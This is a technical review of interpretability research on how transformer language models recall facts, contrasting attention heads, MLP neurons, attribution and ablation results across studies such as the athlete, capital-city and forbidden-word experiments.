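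An attention head can't supply some facts by reading the words of a name, because for given attention weights it can only add up the evidence from each word. Suppose Adam Cole and Ben Dale play basketball, while Adam Dale and Ben Cole play baseball. Whatever scores the head gives "Adam", "Ben", "Cole" and "Dale", the total for the two basketball players equals the total for the two baseball players, so the head can't get all four right. An MLP layer can, because a neuron can respond to "Adam" and "Cole" together.

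### The sports of 1,500 athletes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose athletes for its 2023 study of Pythia 2.8B because one part of a name is rarely enough to tell which sport someone plays. Each prompt contained an example sentence about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by the same sentence for the model to complete about one of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent.

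To measure a component's direct effect, the team replaced its output with the one from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. They passed this change to the final logits but not to the layers in between. Only a small set of components had much effect on the difference between the correct sport's logit and the other sport's, and the six most important heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name.

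The most important of them was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16, counting both from zero). It adds evidence for the sport directly at the final position. It also reads the vector at the last token of the name and writes its output back there, and the other five heads get much of their effect from reading that output. Direct logit attribution credits each of the five with what it adds at the final position, so a list of contributions understates how concentrated the computation is.

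The team then multiplied L16H20's matrices by the output columns for the three sports to get a single linear map, and replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with that map. Accuracy fell from 100 to 98 percent.

The same map recovers the sport poorly when applied to the vector at the end of the name after the first two layers, but by layer 6 it is right about 90 percent of the time. The matrices are the same in both cases, so the layers in between must have added the missing information. Most of it came from their MLPs, since replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average did little harm. L16H20 therefore moves a sport that earlier layers have already retrieved. The model retrieves it even when the prompt contains only the athlete's name.

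In this task, a few heads carry the answer to the final position. But L16H20 is only halfway up a 32-layer model, and the lookup finishes much earlier.

The 98 percent figure measures only how often the map picks the right sport out of three. A lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 5, so the later heads, which the team thinks mostly strengthen the signal, could add a lot to the logit without changing the accuracy. The test also doesn't explain why the model names a sport at all. The team noticed that without the Tiger Woods example, the model often puts considerable weight on "his" or "her".

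### Turning down a memory head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for heads that supply capital cities. Their prompts state a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with wrong capitals. They used direct logit attribution to find heads in Pythia-1.4b that raise the logit of "Warsaw" relative to "London". After testing the candidates on a sample of 200 prompts, they chose head 7 in layer 15, which they call the memory head.

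Multiplying the value vectors of this head, one of 384, by −0.7 reduced the share of answers that gave the true capital from 43 to 4 percent. The share that repeated the false one rose from 26 to 86 percent.

As with the Obama neuron, though, the multiplier is negative, so the experiment shows that the head can control the answer but not how much the model normally depends on it. Strengthening the head raised the share of true capitals only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough because the MLP layers also store facts.

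They also tested an alternative memory head and got similar results, so the chosen head isn't unique. Its weights clearly promote geographical words, while the alternative head's weights are hard to interpret as words.

The chosen head's role didn't extend to other kinds of fact. On CounterFact, a dataset covering many fields, the same multiplier lowered the shares of both true and false answers and raised the share that were neither. Pythia 2.8B also has specialised heads. Google DeepMind found that one of them, L19H24, mattered consistently only for baseball players. If a few heads write the answer, different heads seem to write different kinds of answer.

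### Adding up partial answers

Single-head studies usually compare two candidates of the same kind, such as "Warsaw" and "London". In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) also asked what makes the model name a city or a country at all. They used 106 prompts of the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations, and mainly studied Pythia-2.8b. For each head, they separately calculated what it contributed from the subject words ("The Colosseum") and from the relation words ("is in the country of").

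Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They write what the subject's vector contains, whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. For example, one subject head raises the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise the logits of many countries at once, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads fall between these two ratios and do some of both. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the logits of many countries together.

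None of these has to pick out "Italy" alone. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues describe:

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Mixed heads | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MLP layers | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Total | +6.5 | +2.5 | +4 |

The subject heads don't distinguish Italy from Rome, and the relation heads don't distinguish Italy from Spain. The mixed heads favour Italy by only half a logit. Together, the three groups of heads give Italy 91 percent of the probability shared by these three words. The model's real ranking for the Colosseum prompt includes both kinds of near miss, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

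A real mixed head, L22H15, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's sport, the relation words contribute 1.03 logits to "basketball" and 1.08 to "games" through this head. His name adds 0.40 to "basketball" and roughly 0.27 to "games". The totals are 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that on its own would make "basketball" only about 8 percent more probable than "games".

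Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit (measured relative to the vocabulary average), relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These shares depend on which token the answer is compared with, so their evenness is weaker evidence for gradual accumulation than it may seem. In the invented table, relation heads and MLP layers together supply 3.5 of the 6.5 logits for "Italy" but none of its 2.5-logit lead over "Spain". Subject heads supply 2 logits of that lead. When "Italy" is compared with "Rome" instead, relation heads and MLP layers supply 3.5 logits of a 4-logit lead, and subject heads supply none.

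The injection hypothesis is about evidence for one answer over others of the same kind, such as "Italy" over "Spain". Chughtai and colleagues found that neither the relation heads nor the MLP layers of Pythia-2.8b favour the correct answer over such alternatives, so most of this evidence must come from subject and mixed heads. These make up about two thirds of the ten largest head contributions on an average prompt, so a few heads could be enough. However, looking only at the top ten doesn't rule out many small contributions from the other heads. Additive recall also doesn't imply gradual accumulation, because the contributions could all arrive within a few layers.

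Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effect on later layers in place. They report how this changed the loss, which converts into a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the correct answer:

| Direct contribution removed | Athlete's sport | Landmark's country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 60% |
| Subject heads | 45% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 9% | 1.6% |
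| Mixed heads | 5% | 9% |
| MLP layers | 2% | 21% |

The relative importance of the groups varies by relation. Removing the relation heads does the most damage to the country answers. These heads don't favour the right country, but without them every country scores lower relative to other words. The subject heads hardly matter for sports, probably because the mixed heads also carry the athlete's sport.

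The division into types of head may also change with model size. In Pythia-6.9B, head L26H6 attended only to the relation words but still favoured the correct sport for each athlete. When the study stopped the relation words from attending to the athlete's name, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. In the larger model, information about the athlete had evidently moved to the relation words before L26H6 attended to them.

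Information about the relation is spread across heads in newer models too. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to identify which relation a sentence expresses, such as "child" or "spouse", from activations just before the model names the second person. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With five relations to choose from, the classifiers were 90 to 91 percent accurate when given each head's output separately, and 75 to 87 percent accurate when given the undivided vector at the same point. Accuracy was about 65 percent when they were given only the part of the heads' output that came from the last token of the first name.

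Separate heads may do better partly because the method selects the 3,000 most useful numbers per relation and has far more to choose from when the heads are separate. Recognising that a sentence is about someone's child is also very different from producing the child's name. Popovič and Färber point out that their scores for individual heads explain the classifier's decision, not the language model's computation.

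### Heads that lower an answer

An answer can also become the top prediction because the logits of competing tokens fall. Some heads specialise in lowering a token's logit, and research on them has produced one of the few counts of how many components a behaviour needs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, instructed Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a factual sentence truthfully without using a certain word. The odds of the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when it was the forbidden word than when a wrong answer was. They divided the final vector into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. Then they copied components from the run that forbids the right answer into the run that forbids a wrong one, without recomputing later layers. Copying the 35 most suppressive components, 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, reproduced the full effect. The 13-billion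 and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34 components.

The 35 components are about 3 percent of the total, and no single head comes close to accounting for the behaviour. The strongest, L18H9, lowers the odds of the right answer only by a factor of 2.3, which is 12 percent of the total effect on a logarithmic scale. Some of the other 1,022 components push the answer back up, which partly cancels the effects of others, so the top 35 can match the total while many more are active. A model could need a quite different number of components to recall a fact than to hold one back.

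Some of the suppressing heads also responded to the wrong cue, suppressing "California" when the instructions mentioned the state without forbidding the word. When the instructions forbade only the irrelevant word "floor", the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96 percent of the time. This fell to 18 percent when Wang and colleagues changed the start of the instructions to "You are an obedient assistant from California".

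An attention head that suppresses a word in the prompt can easily appear to be recalling a fact. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer 96 percent of the time. Two heads in the last two layers, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 70 percent of all attention heads' contributions in favour of "Apple" over "Google".

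Neither head retrieves anything about Apple, although on a graph of that lead their effect would look like a textbook case of answer injection. Both attend to the word "Google" and lower its logit, while other parts of the network make "Apple" the runner-up. Multiplying the heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of true answers from about 4 to 50 percent, and removing both heads instead reduced it to 0.65 percent.

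Similar heads stop a model from repeating itself. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle and later layers, the models promoted all three answers, including any they had already given. From layer 28 of 32, attention suppressed the answers already given. The second city's lead over the first would therefore jump near the end of the network, long after the model had recalled both.

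In all three studies, the heads suppress a word that is already in the prompt. "Rome" doesn't appear in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so heads that find their target by attending to it couldn't suppress "Rome" there. If the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" grew in late layers on that prompt, it would need another explanation.

### Answer-writing heads and the measure that finds them

The closest term to "answer injection" in recent work is "answer-writing heads", which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* for heads that "inject answer information into the residual stream". They study long chains of reasoning, such as multiplying large numbers or tracking a state through up to 50 actions, and examine the individual tokens where models tend to go wrong.

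To find the heads, Li and colleagues subtract one head's output from the residual stream just after its attention layer and apply the logit lens with and without it. The score is the relative drop in the answer's probability p:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

The division matters a great deal. Suppose that one head in layer 20 and another in layer 27 each add 1 to the answer's log-odds, but the answer is still improbable at layer 20:

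| | Head in layer 20 | Head in layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the head | 0.10% | 50% |
| Probability with the head | 0.27% | 73% |
| Difference | 0.17 points | 23 points |
| Score s | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Measured by the plain difference, the later head looks about 136 times as important. A search based on that measure would find answer-writing heads almost only in the last few layers, even if earlier heads added just as much to the logit. Li and colleagues divide instead of subtracting because the probabilities in their models barely change in the early layers and then rise sharply at the end.

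Their score has the opposite bias. In the last row, the earlier head scores twice as high for the same change in log-odds. The highest-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about 0.8, which means the answer was about five times as probable with the head as without it. That could be a rise from 10 to 50 percent or from one in a million to five in a million. Measuring the change in log-odds would have avoided both problems.

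Even so, the location of the heads fits other evidence from the same model. The top ten of its 784 heads are mostly in layers 20 to 26 of 28, the same layers where the answer climbs from far down the lens's ranking into its top ten. So on these tasks, a few heads in the last third of the network do seem to write the answer.

These heads probably don't also work out the answer. Six of the top ten were the same whether the model's prediction was right or wrong, which is consistent with their writing whatever answer earlier layers have produced. Li and colleagues could often correct a wrong prediction by removing a single head of another type, which they call a processing head and found mostly in the shallow to middle layers. Their prompts contained the information needed to answer, so the results may not apply to facts stored in the weights.

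### What direct logit attribution misses

Most of these findings rest on direct logit attribution or a similar method, whose percentages are hard to compare across studies because some contributions are negative. Chughtai and colleagues left out several suppressive components when they calculated the shares of 18 to 30 percent. Shares of a net total can exceed 100 percent, as in the forbidden-word example from *Semantic Gravity Wells*, where MLP layers supplied 114 percent.

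Indirect effects are a larger problem. Attribution credits a later MLP layer for its response to a head's output, just as it credits later heads for what they read from L16H20. If attention lowers a repeated city's score by 0.5, and an MLP layer responds by lowering it another 1.5, attribution gives the MLP layer three quarters of the credit for a suppression that attention started. Yan and Jia blocked attention to earlier answers, examined how the MLP outputs changed, and concluded that MLP layers do amplify suppression in this way.

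They describe a similar split between attention and MLP layers in recall itself. In the middle layers, attention at the final position mostly promotes the subject's own name, such as a country's name, and barely promotes the answers. The MLP layers then promote the answers much more than attention ever does. Attention promotes answers somewhat more clearly for cities than for songs or films.

This differs from the athlete study, where the heads delivered the sport itself. The kind of fact may explain the difference. One linear map can carry a choice among three sports, but it would have to carry far more information to deliver the titles of an artist's songs. The first token of a title is also often a common word, which makes a song harder to detect in a head's output with the lens. If heads often deliver only the subject, though, the MLP layers at the final position would have to produce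 the answer from it.

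## MLP layers and neurons that write the answer

The best-known examples of an answer appearing suddenly come from MLP layers. But those layers may mostly raise the logits of capital cities as a group, while the evidence for the particular capital was already in the residual stream.

### One layer, thousands of neurons

Like the final vector, an MLP layer's output is a sum. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as a memory with two parts. The layer compares the incoming vector x with the neuron's key k, and adds the neuron's value v in proportion to the match. Leaving out a constant offset, the output is

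$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\, v_i, \qquad n_i = f(k_i\cdot x)$$

where f is the non-linear function and n with index i is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, so the 12 MLP terms in the full sum split into 36,864 smaller ones. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description. Llama models also scale each activation by a second number computed from x, but their MLP output is a sum of the same kind.

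A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token t is then

$$\text{logit}_i(t) = \frac{n_i\,(v_i\cdot u_t)}{\sigma}$$

again leaving out the learned γ and the subtraction of the mean. The value vector is fixed after training, so a neuron with a positive activation always pushes the same tokens up and the same tokens down, and only the strength varies.

One vector usually promotes a group of tokens, because related words tend to have similar columns in the output matrix. If the columns for "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" share a direction, a neuron that writes in that direction raises all three logits and leaves the differences between them almost unchanged. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that many value vectors promote groups of tokens that people can recognise as a concept.

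The 2020 study examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. Human experts looked at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers, the fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

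The results for value vectors were less clear. In up to 3.5 percent of cases in the upper layers, the top token of a neuron's value vector matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating text fragment. Chance would give 0.0004 percent. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. The study lists matches such as "ship of the line" and "in large part", which are very different from facts about landmarks.

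Between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. The following invented example uses logit contributions to show how this can happen.

| Neuron | Activation | Paris | Rome | French | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +2 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
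| 3 | 1 | +2 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 5 | 1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Whole layer | | +8 | +7 | +6 | +6 |

The most active neuron favours "Rome", and none of the five neurons ranks "Paris" first, but the layer as a whole ranks "Paris" first. Whether this counts as injection depends on whether we count layers or neurons, because a single layer supplies the entire lead of "Paris" but four neurons contribute to it. Setting neuron 2 to zero would make "Rome" win by 7 to 6, although that neuron supplied only a quarter of the "Paris" total. A neuron can therefore be necessary for an answer without storing the fact on its own.

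### From the country to its capital

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the clearest case for sudden insertion by an MLP layer. The researchers gave models one worked example, such as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used the logit lens to read GPT-2 medium's top token at the final position, which was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards (counting its 24 layers from zero). In this example, the switch from country to capital came with layer 19's MLP update.

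Models from GPT-2 small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM showed the same order, first the word from the question and then the answer. The three main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalising a colour word ("brown" to "Brown"), and putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense. The switch usually came about two thirds of the way through the network.

To test whether the MLP update causes the switch, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that layer 19's MLP added on one capital-city prompt. They then ran GPT-2 medium on a nonsense pattern, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which leads the model to predict "China" but doesn't indicate that the answer should be a capital. When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last layers (18 to 23) with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

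The vector made the right capital the top token for only 21.3 percent of countries, compared with success rates of 53.5 percent for capitalisation and 7.8 percent for past tenses. The right capital's typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The vector had no real effect for about 37 percent of capitals, and it occasionally produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In the larger GPT-J, the method also worked well for capitalisation, but only weakly for the other two tasks.

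The successful transfers are also informative about where the fact came from. The inserted vector was the same for every country, so its direct contribution to the logit of "Beijing" was the same whether the prompt was about China or Poland (apart from the division by σ). It can't have told the two countries apart. Suppose these are the logits when the model is predicting a country's name:

| | The country | Its capital | Another capital |
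|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Update | −2 | +4 | +4 |
| After the update | 8 | 11 | 7 |

The right capital moves from second place to first, but its lead over the other capital stays at 4. The residual stream must already have favoured "Beijing" over "Warsaw", unless a later attention layer responded differently to the same vector in the two contexts. The transferable part of the update therefore seems to promote capitals in general. Chughtai and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-2.8b, where MLP layers raised the scores of many countries together.

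Another of Merullo's results fits this reading. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-2 medium usually starts a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is") and gives the capital straight away only 5.6 percent of the time. Inserting the vector raised this to 33 percent. The vector could easily have made the model more likely to answer with a city name, but it's hard to see how a vector from a single prompt could have taught the model that many capitals.

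The transfer may have failed so often partly because the original update on the Poland prompt still contained something specific to Warsaw, which wouldn't help with China. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests another reason, arguing that much of the information in a model's vectors, such as a word's spelling, has nothing to do with meaning, and that this kind of arithmetic works only in the part that represents meaning.

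The switch is also less sudden than it looks from the ranking. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of only one MLP layer, the capital rose in the ranking but didn't reach the top. Any single layer from 18 onwards gave roughly the same improvement, and the logit gap between country and capital changed gradually. They suggest that several MLP layers in a row make similar updates. The switch does happen late, but the "few layers" involved are about six of GPT-2 medium's 24, each with thousands of neurons.

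When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the country stage ("Poland") disappeared and "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16. Removing MLP layers also did much less harm when the answer was in the prompt. After 24 of BLOOM's MLP layers were removed, accuracy on the colour task fell to 1 percent if the model had to capitalise the word, but dropped by only 17 percent if it could copy the word unchanged. These MLP layers evidently matter more for transforming a word than for copying it.

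The mechanism may not apply to the Eiffel Tower. Merullo and colleagues tried six more tasks. When several subjects could share an answer, as with people and their nationalities, they found no stage at which the subject's name ranked first. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is this kind of task, because many landmarks are in Paris.

### Memorised idioms and knowledge neurons

Idioms are a useful comparison because a model can often complete one only by having memorised it. Someone who didn't know the phrase "make a mountain out of a molehill" would struggle to guess its last word. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, studied such completions in GPT-2 and BERT models. They describe two phases, in which early layers move the memorised word to the top of the ranking of candidate words and upper layers then make the model more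 confident in it.

In these cases, the word's probability can rise late even though the model retrieved the word early. But idioms are fixed phrases, so the early layers may only need to recognise them. Answering a question about the Eiffel Tower could easily take more layers, because the question can be worded in many ways and the model has to combine a subject with a relation.

The idea that individual neurons hold facts is best known from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022). They studied BERT, which fills in a missing word in a sentence. They scored each MLP neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the right answer's probability responded at each step. They then kept the neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact, to exclude those that only respond to particular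 wordings. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 30 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about as much.

These changes are moderate. For example, a 30 percent reduction would lower the right answer's probability from 60 percent to 42 percent, which may still be the highest of any answer. The experiment shows that the chosen neurons contribute to the answer, but not that they contain it.

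Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a more basic criticism in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They showed that the same kinds of methods can locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun, which are not facts about the world. They conclude that MLP weights hold complex patterns, but that calling these patterns knowledge oversimplifies them, and that an explanation of recall must also include attention. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found for Barack Obama and other entities avoid part of this problem because each one is selective for an entity. But these neurons help identify the subject near the start of the network and don't write the answer at the end.

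### Adding evidence or changing confidence

Some late neurons change an answer's probability without adding evidence for it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a small group of related tokens, from suppression neurons, which lower them. Prediction neurons become common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons predominate near the end. A suppression neuron that lowers "Rome" increases the lead of "Paris", but one that lowers all years or all pronouns makes both cities more probable without favoring either.

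Entropy neurons don't favour any token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found them in the last layers of several model families with up to 7 billion parameters. Their value vectors are unusually long but point mostly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. They still affect the output because they lengthen the residual stream. This increases σ, and the final normalisation divides every logit by σ.

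Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 before this division, and these are the only two candidates:

| | σ | Lead in logits | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons strongly active | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Entropy neurons moderately active | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Entropy neurons almost inactive | 1 | 4 | 98% |

The evidence is the same in all three rows. Direct logit attribution with a fixed σ would give these neurons contributions close to zero, even though they move the probability by 25 points. On a graph of probabilities, a change in σ in the last layer could look like the layer adding or removing evidence for "Paris". But the change in σ never alters the order of the candidates, so it can't explain why "Paris" overtakes "Rome".

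Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token appears in text. These neurons can change the model's answer without using any information about the subject. For example, if "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 0.5 and late neurons add 1 more to "Sydney" than to "Canberra" because it's a more common word, the model will give the wrong capital of Australia.

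The last layers don't always make a model more confident. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tested several open models on multiple-choice exam questions and found that the upper layers correct a model's confidence after it has largely settled on an option. If a model is 95 percent confident at that point but right only 80 percent of the time, lowering its confidence makes its probabilities more accurate. So a late fall in the probability of "Paris" needn't mean a layer has suppressed the fact.

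### Why comparisons of MLP layers and attention disagree

The most direct recent comparison favours MLP layers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that each model had answered correctly, set the outputs of seven neighbouring MLP layers at a time to zero, and measured the fall in the answer's log probability. The effect was largest at layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect also peaked at layers 12–18 but was spread more widely.

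The Mistral result fits the injection hypothesis better than the Llama result, which is rather early. Neither identifies the layers precisely, because Ryu and colleagues tested only five overlapping windows and none below layer 8. They excluded the lower layers to avoid confusing factual recall with basic language processing, which is reasonable, but it means the test couldn't have found a peak below layer 8.

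They then compared the two types of component:

| Outputs set to zero | Fall in log-probability | Equivalent reduction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 9.6 | about 15,000-fold |
| Attention layers | 3.9 | about 47-fold |
| Both | 8.4 | about 4,600-fold |

(The last column assumes natural logarithms.) Removing both did less harm than removing only the MLP layers. If every component added evidence for the answer, removing more of them should have done more harm. One explanation is that without the MLP outputs, the attention layers receive vectors unlike any in training and produce harmful outputs. Some of the 9.6 would then reflect disruption caused by the intervention rather than evidence the MLP layers normally supply.

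The disruption is somewhat selective, since it barely affected words like "the" and "of". But those words are easy to predict from the surrounding text and would probably survive a fair amount of damage anyway. Wrong answers also depended on these layers. When the models made factual errors, the wrong tokens showed unusually large effects more often than other tokens did. The MLP layers in these spans therefore support specific names whether or not they're correct.

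*Beyond Importance* swapped the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer between prompts and found that late MLP layers passed on about three times as much of the disturbance as late attention. Other experiments in the same study suggest that the disturbance mostly concerned the relation. Its score was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation. So the three-to-one ratio mainly describes how a signal like "name a country" or "name an employer" travels through the network, rather than how much late MLP layers contribute to the answer.

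Information about the subject took a different route. Swapping the output of attention layer 9 (the tenth of 12) scored 0.067 when the prompts differed in both parts but 0.014 when they shared a subject. When *Beyond Importance* swapped late components directly, this attention layer scored 0.045 and the best late MLP layer scored 0.030. A single head, L9H8, scored 0.041 in the head-by-head test, so it accounts for most of the attention layer's effect if that score is comparable. Late attention may therefore matter more than any one late MLP layer in determining which country or employer to name.

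The study also kept only the first MLP layer and attention layer 9 at the final position, setting the other 22 attention and MLP layers to zero there. Without any late MLP layer, the right answer kept 78.5 percent of its average lead over a wrong one, but accuracy at choosing between the two fell from 91 to 70 percent (guessing would give 50). Keeping four layers instead of two reduced the average lead to 50 percent of its original size, so the layers' contributions don't simply add up under such heavy intervention.

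These results can be consistent with attribution studies that give most of the credit to heads, because removal and attribution measure different things. Suppose an MLP layer looks up "Paris" at the position of "Tower", a head carries it to the final position and adds 3 to its logit, and a later MLP layer responds to the head's output by adding 1:

| Component | Credit under attribution | Loss when removed |
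|---|---|---|
| MLP layer at "Tower" | 0 | 4 |
| Attention head | 3 | 4 |
| MLP layer at the final position | 1 | 1 |

Attribution assigns three quarters of the total to attention, but removing either the head or all the MLP layers eliminates the full 4. The losses in the last column add up to 9, more than twice the actual total, because the steps depend on one another. Neither column measures how much of the fact each component stores.

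The two kinds of study also often use different comparisons. Ryu's measure, the answer's probability, includes the effect of anything that promotes a whole category of answers, such as cities, whereas the athlete study compared only the names of sports.

Results also depend on the token positions where researchers intervene. An intervention at the final position can't remove a lookup at the subject's tokens, while one across the whole prompt removes both the lookup and any later writing of the answer. Ryu and colleagues say they ablate at the step where the model produces the answer. But when they generate text, they store the ablated model's activations separately, which suggests that its MLP layers may be missing at earlier positions too. If so, the strong MLP signal would include lookups at the subject's tokens.

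### MLP layers in errors about known facts

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat several wordings of the same factual prompts and compared those it answered correctly with those it got wrong. When the model was right, attention and MLP layers contributed about equally to the answer's logit, mostly around layer 20 of 32. When it was wrong, MLP layers near the end lowered the right answer's logit and raised the wrong answer's.

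In most failures, however, the late MLP layers had no leading right answer to suppress. For each type of fact, Jiang and colleagues identified the intermediate layer where the right answer ranked first most often. At that layer, it ranked first on average in 78 percent of successful prompts but only 31 percent of failed ones. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) also found that some errors start much earlier, when lower MLP layers supply no useful information about the subject.

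The wrong outputs weren't always false facts, either. In a sample of about 200 errors, only slightly more than half named a wrong entity. When the prompt ended "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information". A late MLP layer that raises "not" over "mathematics" may be promoting a cautious way of answering that is common in chat models, without affecting what the model has retrieved about Barrow.

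Jiang and colleagues also report that, under the tuned lens, the probability of right answers rose steeply in the middle to late layers, while wrong answers already had some probability in the first layers and gained more without a clear jump. A classifier trained on these curves could tell right outputs from wrong ones with up to 88 percent accuracy. However, the classifier may partly be detecting common words rather than a difference between sudden recall and gradual error, because trained lenses favour common words in early layers and evasive answers often start with them.

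Models that describe images show a similar contrast. In an example from *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025), "black" was the top prediction throughout the middle layers until the wrong word "red" replaced it in the last two. Across many examples, the study found that correct words had usually ranked first in the output of some attention or MLP layer, while the wrong words that replaced them never had. The wrong words gained a little from many layers until they overtook the correct ones. A sudden late change in the top prediction can therefore come from gradual accumulation, at least when the model is wrong about an image.

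## Answers that are copied or computed instead of recalled

Gao's sentiment control was a poor test of whether late arrival is specific to facts. Tasks where the model copies its answer from the prompt or computes it make a better comparison. If these answers also arrive late and through a few components, the same pattern in a factual answer isn't evidence that the late components store the fact.

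### Choosing a letter

A model answers a multiple-choice question in two separate steps, first choosing an option and then outputting its letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two standard tests and an easy task of their own. In the easy task, the model is told that corn is yellow and then asked to choose corn's colour from four lettered options. It can answer without stored knowledge by finding the letter next to "yellow".

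In an experiment on multiple-choice questions, researchers reordered the options so that the right letter changed from A to B, then copied the final position's vector from the B version of the prompt into the A version. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, the answer stayed at A when they copied the vector before layer 24 and changed to B when they copied it at layer 24 or later. When they patched attention heads separately on one of the standard tests, a single head accounted for the effect at layer 24.

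The choice appears later in the logit lens. The chosen letter's logit rises most at layers 26 and 29, and its lead over the other letters comes from attention at layers 26, 27 and 29. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contribute noticeably to any letter. The MLP layers also raise the letters' logits, but by about the same amount for all four, much as Pythia's MLP layers promote countries in general. Direct logit attribution would therefore attribute most of the letter's lead to heads that act after the model has chosen.

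The head at layer 24 may write an option's position in the list rather than its letter. When Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct option in the same position but relabelled the options with numbers, copying the vector changed the output only from layer 29 onward. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the lens shows some probability on A, B, C and D, which aren't in the prompt, before the model switches abruptly to the correct label at layer 29. On a graph of that label's probability, the answer would seem to appear suddenly, although the model had probably chosen the option several layers earlier.

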